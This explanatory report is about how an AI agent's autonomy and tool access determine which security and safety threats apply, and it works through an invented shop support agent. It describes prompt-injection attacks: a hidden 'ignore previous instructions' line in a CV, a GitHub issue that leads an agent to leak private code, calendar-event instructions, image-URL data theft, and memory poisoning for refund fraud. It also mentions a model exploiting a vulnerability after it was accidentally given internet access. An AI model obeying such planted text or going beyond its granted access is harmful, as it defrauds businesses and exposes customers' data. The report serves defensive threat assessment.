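# How an AI agent's autonomy and tool access determine which threats apply to it

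## What autonomy, tool access and threat categories mean

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function the agent calls to read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). What can go wrong depends largely on which tools the agent has and how much it does before a person checks its work. For example, an agent that only drafts letters might write a bad one, but if it also controls a payment account, it can lose money overnight. Joint guidance from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies links agents' autonomy to risks such as privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that nobody meant to grant.

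A threat category is a set of ways things can go wrong that share the same preconditions. In memory poisoning, for example, an attacker plants false information in the agent's memory, and the agent later relies on it. This threat requires lasting memory, so designers of an agent without it can rule the category out. The same reasoning works for most other categories, provided the description of the agent is accurate.

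### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how a model uses tools. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model emits a structured request for one of them, ordinary software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then makes another request or finishes. The software that runs this loop is usually called a *harness*, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term in that sense.

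Suppose a customer writes to a shop about a lost parcel. The harness passes the message to the model along with the list of tools. The model asks to look up the order, and the harness queries the database and returns a record showing that the parcel was shipped but never delivered. The model then requests a refund of €60. The harness can pay the refund, refuse it, or hold the request until an employee approves it. Every action passes through a step like this, so a developer can change an agent's autonomy without changing the model. However, the developer does not always control this step. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the developer normally sees the calls only after they have run.

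The design of a tool also limits what a request can do. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* advises against making the model fill in values that the program already knows. In its example of a refund tool, the function need not accept an order number from the model if the program supplies it. OpenAI recommends this for reliability, but it also has a security benefit because someone who manipulates the model cannot redirect the refund to a different order.

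Each tool connects to a system with its own rules. A permission is a rule about which operations an account may carry out and on which data. A credential is the password, key or token that proves to the system which account is calling. Agents often work under their own service accounts and keys. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit software-security project, warns that they can also inherit excessive permissions from a user's session. So a tool named "draft reply" may use the credential of an account that is also allowed to delete the mailbox.

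Where a limit is enforced matters as much as what it forbids. An instruction telling the model not to issue refunds above €200 is only more text for it to process, and it may not comply, whereas a check in the payment software does not depend on the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends placing such fixed controls outside the agent, where manipulating the model cannot bypass them. This works only if every path to the payment system includes the check.

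Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026). When the MCP project released the current version in July, it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The standard defines how an agent and a tool exchange requests, but not how much autonomy the agent has. Its specification lets the model discover and invoke tools automatically, and adds that there "should" always be a person able to deny a call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An application that never asks anyone can still conform, because in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation and "must" marks a requirement.

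### The support agent

In an invented example, an online shop builds three versions of a support agent that answers customers' mail.

| Version | What it can read | What it can do | Human approval | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail and orders | Draft replies | A person sends every reply | None |
| 2 | Mail and orders | Send mail; refund up to €200 | A person approves each mail and refund | Within a session |
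| 3 | Mail and orders | Send mail; refund up to €200 | None | Within and across sessions |

In all three versions, the agent works with no other agents and cannot run code. Version 2 mainly adds tools. In version 3, the shop removes the approvals and adds a long-term memory. If version 3 faces more threats, some come from the missing approvals and others from the memory.

### Prompt injection

Anyone who knows the shop's address can send text to the support agent. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so.

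David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training and marking can make an attack harder, but David C thinks it may never be possible to rule one out. He advises designers to assume that an attack can succeed and to ask what it would then achieve. For an agent with tools, that is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

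For version 1 of the support agent, that means a misleading draft, which an employee may not notice. For version 3, it means refunds and mail sent in the shop's name. The €200 limit applies to each refund, so the agent could issue fifty of them, totaling €10,000, without anyone approving them.

### Autonomy, tool access and capability

Tool access is everything the agent can read and change through its tools and credentials. Autonomy is how far the agent decides and acts without a person starting, approving or stopping the action. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* makes much the same distinction but calls tool access "agency". "Tool access" is less ambiguous because "agency" has other meanings elsewhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, for example, defines agency as the capacity to act purposefully towards goals and uses "action space" for what the agent can reach.

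An agent can have high autonomy and little tool access, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that runs all day in the background of an application, unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool. The most harm it can do is return wrong results. An agent with a shell on a company's main servers could do far more damage, but if an engineer has to approve every command, it has little autonomy and can only do damage the engineer allows. AWS concludes that tool access calls for boundaries and permissions, while autonomy calls for oversight. But its matrix increases both together from one scope to the next, so neither of these agents fits it neatly.

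Capability, meaning how well the model performs its tasks, is separate from autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weaker one work alone on a narrow job. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare this to an employee who is able to do a task but still needs a signature. They work at ExxonMobil and applied the idea to one of the company's data-engineering agents, deliberately giving it less autonomy than its abilities would have supported.

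Data from real use also support this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or someone interrupts it. Among the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile), that time nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone drove it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The default setting at that time required approval for each action. Anthropic has since made an "auto mode" the default on several subscription plans, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Anthropic concludes that autonomy belongs to a deployment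 and is not a fixed property of a model, so an assessor cannot look up an agent's autonomy in the model's documentation.

Capability still matters, because it affects how often the agent errs and whether it notices. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent mail, ran shell commands and managed files on their own, yet they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as the upper limit on the autonomy an organisation should consider, and the organisation then chooses a level at or below it. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), so a high published autonomy rating may only mean that the agent is capable.

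### Security threats and safety threats

A security threat needs an attacker who manipulates or compromises the agent. A safety threat arises from the agent's own errors or aims, or from a user who directs it to do harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the underlying distinction with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental damage. An attacker can cause the same damage and recompute the checksum to hide it, so defending against one requires cryptography with a secret key.

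The same is true of an agent's actions. If the support agent refunds €200 to the wrong person, a hidden instruction in an email may have caused it, or the agent may have misread an order number. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that whether a rule for agents counts as a safety or a security requirement depends on the source of risk one has in mind rather than on the rule's wording. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) notes that a security failure such as prompt injection often leads to a safety harm, while errors cause safety harms with no attacker involved.

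Authors disagree about whether deliberate misuse is a matter of safety or security. Lin and colleagues define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and place deliberate exploitation under security, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adopts their definition of safety. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues discuss, counts malicious use as a safety matter. A practical reason to treat harmful users of an agent with tools as a safety problem is that defences against injected text will not stop them. When an employee tells the support agent to refund a friend who bought nothing, the agent is obeying the person it is supposed to obey, and nobody has tricked it or broken into it.

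### When a threat category applies

A threat category applies to an agent when its preconditions hold, and there are typically three. Something must trigger the harmful action, such as untrusted input, a bad instruction from a user or a faulty goal. The agent must have a tool that can do the damage. It must also be able to act without a person's approval, and the more autonomy it has, the more actions it can take this way.

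All three versions of the support agent read mail from strangers, so anyone can attempt refund fraud by prompt injection. The threat does not apply to version 1, which has no refund tool. Version 2 has the tool, but the fraud succeeds only if an employee approves the refund. In version 3, only the €200 limit restricts the fraud. The versions differ in the same way when the shop gives the agent a faulty goal. If the shop tells the agent to close complaints as fast as possible, paying every claimant is an effective way to do it, but only version 3 could do this without an employee's approval.

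Some threat categories have preconditions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can make an agent with all three collect the data and send it out. Version 1 reads private orders and strangers' mail, but only a person can send its drafts. Versions 2 and 3 can send mail themselves. David C passes on a stricter rule of thumb from an online discussion: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the support agent could not issue refunds while processing mail from the general public, who may not issue them.

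This requires judgment for two reasons. First, agents can chain tools in unexpected ways, so the means may be a combination that appears on no list. OWASP gives the example of an agent that fetches sensitive data through one tool and then includes it in an answer that a user can see, although each tool enforced its own restrictions. Second, checks vary in strength. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls it sampled from its customers' agents had a human in the loop in some way, and it regards its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The figure also doesn't measure how closely those people reviewed the calls, and an employee who approves two hundred refunds in an afternoon is a weaker check than one who approves five.

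### Ranks and quantities

Assessors usually express autonomy, likelihood and impact as levels on an ordinal scale, where the order of the values matters but the distances between them mean nothing. *Agents of Chaos*, for instance, describes its six-level autonomy scale as ordinal. Multiplying such ranks can mislead. Suppose threat A has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4 on scales from 1 to 5, and threat B has 3 for both. The products are 8 and 9, so B looks worse. But if likelihood 2 means one incident in 100 months and likelihood 3 means one in 50, while impact 3 means a loss of €1,000 and impact 4 means €20,000, then A costs €200 a month on average and B €20. The ranks are correct, but multiplying them treats impact 4 as a third larger than impact 3, when the loss is twenty times as large. Averaging ranks can mislead for the same reason. Anthropic had its model Claude score the risk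 and autonomy of nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10, and describes the scores as comparative indicators rather than precise measurements. It still averaged them within groups of similar actions, which makes sense only if the steps on the scale are about equal in size.

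## Listing what the agent can read and change

To judge whether a threat category applies, an assessor needs to know what each of the agent's tools can access. A tool inventory records this in a table with one row per tool. The inventory is quick to draw up for a small agent like the support agent, but easy to get wrong, because an agent can often access more than its list of tools shows.

### The tool inventory

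Each row states what the tool reads, what it changes, whose credentials it uses, whether anyone can undo the effect, and who supplies the tool. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it has read or write access, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it requires and how much money is at stake. Here is an inventory for the support agent, with invented accounts and suppliers.

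| Tool | Versions | Reads | Changes | Credentials | Can anyone undo it? | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | 1, 2, 3 | All mail to the shop | Nothing | Shop's mailbox account | Nothing to undo | Mail company |
| Look up order | 1, 2, 3 | Names, addresses, purchases, delivery notes | Nothing | Order database account | Nothing to undo | The shop |
| Save draft | 1 | Nothing | Drafts folder | Shop's mailbox account | Yes | Mail company |
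| Send mail | 2, 3 | Nothing | Recipient's inbox | Shop's mailbox account | No | Mail company |
| Refund up to €200 | 2, 3 | Nothing | Shop's bank balance | Payment account key | Only if the recipient pays it back | Payment company |
| Long-term memory | 3 | Notes from earlier sessions | The same notes | Agent's own account | Yes, if the shop keeps old copies | The shop |

Under "reads", the assessor needs to list each system, whether its content is private, and whether outsiders can write any of it, since a tool that changes nothing can still bring an attacker's instructions into the conversation. The mailbox holds private content, and strangers can send messages to it. The order database also contains strangers' text, even though the shop runs it, because customers type their own delivery notes.

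Version 1 saves its drafts through an account that can also send mail. That extra permission is harmless only while the agent has no other way to use the account.

Whether anyone can undo an effect depends partly on what happens when the tool runs twice. Looking up an order twice is harmless, but if the payment company pays a €60 refund and its confirmation gets lost, the harness may repeat the request and trigger a second €60 refund. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and a refund tool is idempotent only if someone designed it to be.

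MCP lets a supplier label a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat) or "open-world" (able to deal with outside parties). The labels are optional, and Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that many servers (the programs that offer tools to agents) ship without them. When labels are missing, an application should assume that the tool can write, destroy and reach outside parties, and that repeating a call is unsafe. An inventory that copies the labels records only the supplier's description of each tool. A tool labelled read-only may still delete files, so the standard requires applications to distrust labels from any server they have no other reason to trust. An assessor can check a read-only label by giving the tool an account without write permission.

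### Ways to classify tools

The simplest classification divides tools into read-only, write-only and read/write. In the support agent, order lookup is read-only, the refund tool is write-only, and long-term memory is read/write. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, also distinguishes whether the system being accessed is a sandbox (a sealed-off test area), the organisation's own or someone else's.

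The read/write division shows whether a tool can change anything, but it puts saving a draft and paying out €200 in the same class. It also classes web-reading tools as read-only, even though they can leak data. To read a web page, an agent sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an attacker can get the agent to put a customer's name and order into that address. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible way out for stolen data, even if it only loads an image.

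A second classification sorts tools by purpose. Perception tools gather information, reasoning tools help the model plan or calculate, and action tools change something outside the model. It comes from NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards institute released in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. The classification works well for describing what an agent is for, but it is awkward for security because it groups memory with calculators and scratchpads as reasoning tools. Unlike a calculator, long-term memory in version 3 can store a stranger's text and return it in a later session.

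Workshop participants proposed seven approaches to a taxonomy but did not settle on one: by function, access, risk, reliability, modality (the form in which the agent uses the tool, such as text or robot commands), ease of monitoring, and autonomy. Some suggested combining several. NIST worked out one combination, a grid of access level (read-only, constrained write or unrestricted write) against environment (trusted or untrusted). A coding agent in a trusted code repository has unrestricted write access in a trusted environment. An agent that controls a whole computer has unrestricted write access in an untrusted environment. NIST classes browser use as constrained write in an untrusted environment.

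Unlike the read/write division, the grid accounts for where the agent's input comes from. But it doesn't account for private data or approvals, so versions 2 and 3 of the support agent fall in the same cell.

OpenAI divides tools into data, action and orchestration tools. Orchestration tools are other agents, and they are easy to overlook in an inventory. One of OpenAI's examples is a refund agent. An agent that can call it can obtain refunds without having a refund tool of its own.

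These classes help the assessor sort a long inventory, but they don't show whose credentials a tool uses or who supplies it, so the assessor still needs the inventory's individual rows.

### What developers install

Classifications also let researchers count tools across many agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Stein then removed duplicates, servers that nobody had starred, and entries that were not really servers or had no clearly defined tools, which left 19,388. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and human validators agreed with it in 81% of cases.

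Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the sixteen months. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, gives the starting figure as 24%.) The main cause was the spread of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. The number of servers that can make payments also grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Stein counted each installation of a server as one "use" of every tool on it, whether or not an agent called the tool. The installation counts were download figures for 3,854 of the servers, taken from the two main registries for JavaScript and Python software. If a server with four tools that read files and six that edit them is installed a thousand times, that counts as 4,000 uses of perception tools and 6,000 of action tools, even if the agents only read files. The 65% is therefore the share of action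 tools among the tools that came with installed servers, which is closer to a measure of access than of behaviour.

The downloads also leave out remotely run servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. In the JavaScript registry, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so a few popular browser tools could produce much of the rise, and misclassifying one of them would shift the result. Stein took the tool lists for all servers created before October 2025 from a snapshot on the first of that month, so the figures for late 2024 use lists collected almost a year later.

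The trend is probably more reliable than the levels, since most of these problems affect the whole period. A simple count of published tools doesn't show the trend. Only 36% of them are action tools, and most read or analyse, but the servers that developers install most often can act. An assessor today should expect to find action tools in an agent's inventory, quite possibly including one that operates a browser.

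### Why combinations matter more than counts

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what can go wrong. An agent with twenty tools that search a company's own manuals might be fairly harmless, while a single server can be enough for data theft. Willison describes a GitHub server that let an agent read public issues (reports that anyone can post), read private code, and submit proposed changes that others could see. An attacker could post an issue telling the agent to copy private code into a proposed change.

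That one server supplied all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and outward communication. More often the parts come from different sources. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project describes an attack that researchers demonstrated with a calendar server and a tool that runs code. The attacker put instructions in the description of a calendar event, and the agent read them and could use the code tool to act on them. A review of the calendar server alone would have found only a tool that reads appointments. The project concludes that risk depends on the session, meaning everything the agent has available during one run, and that no label on a single tool can capture it.

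This also limits what suppliers can fix. According to Willison, they have usually responded to such attacks on their own products by closing the outward channel. When a user connects one company's mail tool to another company's web tool, neither company can close that channel.

Filters that try to recognise malicious text are not a reliable substitute. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. The tailored attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. These results support David C's advice to assume that an attack can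 succeed and to look at what the agent's tools would then allow.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the three. If a job needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check. Meta modeled the rule on a 2019 rule from the Chromium browser project, which tells programmers to choose no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison, 2025).

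The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's rule adds changes of state, so it also covers an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting files or paying out money. Willison welcomed this but found a mistake in Meta's diagram, which showed the properties as three overlapping circles and labelled the overlap of any two "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, for instance in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

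Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but also more dependent on what counts as "sensitive". A variant of the support agent might read strangers' mail and issue refunds but be unable to see orders or send anything. The trifecta is incomplete because the agent cannot send data out. Under the Rule of Two, the answer depends on whether the payment system is sensitive. If it is, the refund tool counts under both B and C, so with the strangers' mail the agent has all three properties. An assessor who thinks of B as "private data" would pass this agent, although a stranger could use it to obtain refunds.

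Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or the milder results of prompt injection, such as a false statement in a reply. Meta adds that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also suits some useful agents poorly, such as background processes where asking a person would defeat the purpose.

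### Both rules applied to the support agent

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private data or sensitive systems | Orders and mail | Orders, mail and payments | Orders, mail and payments |
| Outward communication | Only if a person sends the draft | After approval | Yes |
| Changes of state | Drafts | Refunds, after approval | Refunds and memory |
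| Lethal trifecta | Incomplete | Complete, but a person must approve | Complete |
| Rule of Two | Satisfied | Satisfied through approval | Broken |

Version 1 passes both tests as long as a draft stays inside the shop until someone sends it, which depends on the employee's mail program. If the program loads images from the web, an attacker can have the agent insert an image whose address contains a customer's details, and the program will send that address out when the employee opens the draft. The shop can prevent this by showing drafts as plain text. The employee should also avoid clicking unfamiliar links in a draft, since a link can carry data in the same way.

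Version 2's protection depends on the approvals, so the employee has to see the full text and recipient of each email, and the amount and recipient of each refund, before approving it. An "approve reply" button with only a summary beside it would formally satisfy the rule but stop very little.

Version 3 has all three properties and no approval. Meta analyzes a similar mail assistant and suggests removing one property at a time. Accepting mail only from trusted senders would remove A, but a customer-service agent has to read mail from strangers. Without B, it couldn't look up orders. The shop could restrict C by allowing the agent to write only to the address on an order, but an attacker can become a customer by buying something cheap, and the agent may then send them other people's details. The shop would therefore also have to restrict reading, so that while the agent handles a message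 it can open only the sender's own orders. Neither restriction stops false refund claims, so the shop also needs a check in the payment software or a person to review them.

Version 3's long-term memory can also carry an attack from one session to the next. Meta's rule applies to each session separately and treats a fresh context window (the text available to the model) as a clean start, so the shop might try to satisfy it by reading strangers' mail in one session and handling payments in another. But if the agent reads a malicious mail on Monday and stores a note such as "this customer is entitled to refunds without proof", Tuesday's payment session begins with the attacker's text in its context. For an agent with lasting memory, the assessor should therefore count the properties over all sessions that share the memory.

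### Declared and effective access

An agent's declared access is what it can do according to its tool list. Its effective access is what it can actually do by combining its tools and credentials. Both rules give the wrong answer if the assessor knows only the declared access. Sometimes the two differ because of a setup mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta model exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular, the company testing it, had inadvertently given it internet access. But they can also differ when everyone has configured the agent as intended.

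A shell or a browser takes up one row in the inventory but can do the work of many tools. IMDA points out that an agent with a computer and a browser can do whatever a person could do with them, without anyone defining a tool for each action. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the user's login, or by running code if it has the right access tokens, so removing the Drive tool closes only one route. Signs that the inventory has missed such routes include a single name in the logs, such as "run command", that covers very different kinds of work, or a change in a system that the inventory does not mention. The remedy is to replace the shell's row with rows for everything its account can reach, including files, network addresses and any passwords stored on the machine.

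Chains of permitted tools are harder to spot because each step is allowed. Version 3 can take information from three places (mail, orders and memory) and put it in three (outgoing mail, refunds and memory), which makes nine routes. Most are part of its job. The agent answers customers by moving order information into outgoing mail, and an attacker would steal customer data by the same route. Fraud would use the route from incoming mail to refunds, and the note in Monday's session gets stored through the route from incoming mail to memory. A fourth source, such as a supplier's website, would add three more routes but only one row. Each call in a theft looks normal in the logs, so the theft is visible only in the sequence of calls, for example when the agent opens one customer's order and then writes to someone else. An assessor can look for such chains in advance by pairing every source with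 every destination and asking what an attacker could do with each pair.

A tool can do more when it inherits a user's credentials. A browser in which nobody has logged in can read public pages, but the same browser with an employee's logins can do whatever that employee can. OpenAI offers both settings in its Atlas browser, and Willison regards the logged-out mode as a well-tested way to limit the damage. He often has coding agents use a browser that has none of his logins. An agent that inherits its users' rights may be able to open the payroll for a manager but not for a trainee, even though its tools are the same. Another sign of inherited rights is a record that names an employee who was on holiday at the time. Assessors can find out what an account may do from the system that grants the rights. If the agent works for several people, they should assess it with the rights of the most powerful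 one.

Finally, tools change after someone has reviewed them. A supplier that runs the server can add or alter a tool without the customer installing anything. Local copies can change too. Stein quotes a typical installation command that fetches the latest version of a browser tool, so two machines set up a month apart may get different software. The shop can tell that its inventory is out of date when an unlisted tool appears in the logs, or when a tool listed as read-only changes something. To catch this sooner, the shop can pin the version it installs, store the descriptions it reviewed, and configure the harness not to start if the current descriptions differ. These checks don't detect a tool that behaves differently under an unchanged description. For those cases, the shop has to rely on the permissions of the account it gives the tool and on repeating its tests from time to time.

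## Setting the agent's autonomy level

The tool inventory lists what an agent can reach, and the autonomy level records how much the agent can do with that access before a person steps in. Several published scales define such levels, but they measure different things, so one agent can rank low on one scale and high on another. The assessor also needs evidence of the agent's actual level in use, which may be higher than documented.

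### What the main scales measure

Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment. A better-known descendant is SAE J3016, the car industry's standard, which runs from Level 0 (the driver does everything) to Level 5 (the car needs no driver).

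TrustX adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which describe the role left to the user:

- **L1, operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **L2, collaborator:** both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent leads the work and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- **L4, approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
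- **L5, observer:** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels of autonomy modelled on J3016. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, offers the scale as a draft for discussion. At Level 0 the agent only informs people, who take every action themselves. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a person approves a plan, which the agent then carries out. A Level 3 agent acts alone within set boundaries, such as a spending limit, and refers everything else to a person. At Level 4 people only monitor the agent. A Level 5 agent can set its own goals, and Reavis thinks no company should deploy one today.

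In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give each agent four ratings rather than a single number: autonomy (A.0 to A.5), efficacy (E.0 to E.5), goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the agent's power to change its surroundings. It depends on the agent's level of influence, from observation only to comprehensive, and on whether its environment is simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. An agent with constrained influence gets E.1 in a simulated environment, E.2 in a mediated one and E.3 in a physical one. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both have autonomy A.3, but AlphaGo's efficacy is E.1, because its moves affect only a game, while Claude's is E.3.

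The support agent's three versions fit these scales roughly as follows.

| Scale | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L1 or L2 | L4 | L4 or L5 |
| Reavis | 0 | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | E.2 | E.2 | E.3 |

The scales differ most on version 2, in which the agent reads the mail, works out what the customer is owed and writes the reply, and the employee only signs off. Feng and colleagues rate an agent by who leads the work, so on their scale the employee is an approver and the agent is at L4. Reavis rates an agent by what can happen without approval. No mail or refund can go out that way, so the agent is at Level 1. A manager who hears "level 4" without the name of the scale could picture either version 2 or an agent whose actions nobody approves.

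Feng and colleagues' scale can also give two versions the same level despite an important difference in human oversight. If version 3 passes claims above €200 to an employee, that employee is an approver too, so versions 2 and 3 both sit at L4, even though a person sees every refund in version 2 and none up to €200 in version 3. It is also somewhat unclear who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here could be the customer, but the levels make sense for the support agent only if the assessor treats the shop's employee as the user.

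In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile, goal complexity and generality are the same for all three versions because the job is the same. Efficacy rises from E.2 in version 2 to E.3 in version 3, even though the mail and refund tools do not change, because without the approvals the agent no longer works through a person. Efficacy therefore partly counts autonomy a second time. The grid also has no level that fits a refund, which is not physical but needs no human intermediary, so rating it E.3 groups it with physical actions.

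The same term can mean different things in different autonomy scales. In one of the scales that *Defining AI Agents* compares, the "consultant" is the AI, which waits for a person to call on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user.

Reavis's scale is the most useful of the three for deriving threats, because a threat often depends on whether the agent can act without approval. AWS's scopes mix autonomy with tool access, and OWASP's scoring formula has only three autonomy values. However, level 4 of Reavis's scale includes human monitoring, so the scale has no level for an agent that acts without approval or monitoring, unless the agent also sets its own goals.

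### Design documents

Specifications, product pages and default settings show the autonomy level the developer intended. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) used such public material to rate 30 widely used agents on the L1 to L5 scale. Chat assistants were mostly rated L1 to L3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt. The five browser agents were rated L4 to L5. Users of two of them, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, cannot easily step in until the task is finished.

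Business platforms have different autonomy levels during design and after deployment. While an employee builds an agent, any AI help with the design works at L1 or L2. Once deployed, the agent often runs at L3 to L5, and an incoming email or a database change can trigger it with no person involved. The support agent would belong in this group, and an assessor who saw only a demonstration of the building tool would rate its autonomy too low.

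The Index also reports that command-line agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, whereas browser agents tend to ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously had none. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once.

These ratings describe what the products allowed at the end of 2025, not how customers used them. Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable version a customer could readily set up, and they ran no experiments. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The Index included only agents that reached at least L2, so it cannot be used to estimate how common low autonomy is.

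To check a developer's claim, Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks, first without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, and the agent gets the level at which it first succeeds. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. However, the result also depends on the agent's capability. An error-prone agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and receive a lower level, although in use it would act as freely as an L5 agent.

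### Code inspection

An assessor with access to the harness can read how it handles approvals. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this without running the agent, which is cheaper and avoids accidents during testing. The method rates each of five attributes at one of three levels. Actions and environment make up the agent's "impact", while orchestration (how the harness sequences the agents' steps), human involvement and observability make up "oversight".

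Three researchers used the method to score ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and then agreed on a result for each. Much of the scoring relies on specific settings in the code. For human involvement, for instance, `human_input_mode` can be "always", "terminate" or "never". For the environment, the researchers checked whether the agent runs code inside a Docker container, which separates the code from the rest of the machine. The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far the researchers agreed beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

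| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at highest | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Restricted internet, memory and computing power | Internet and the local machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | No limit on interactions | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
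| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was fairly good (0.64), but agreement on actions was poor. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so no single setting shows everything the agent can do. The tool inventory is a better source. What Cihon and colleagues call impact is mostly tool access, so an assessor who has already recorded tool access should not count it again as autonomy.

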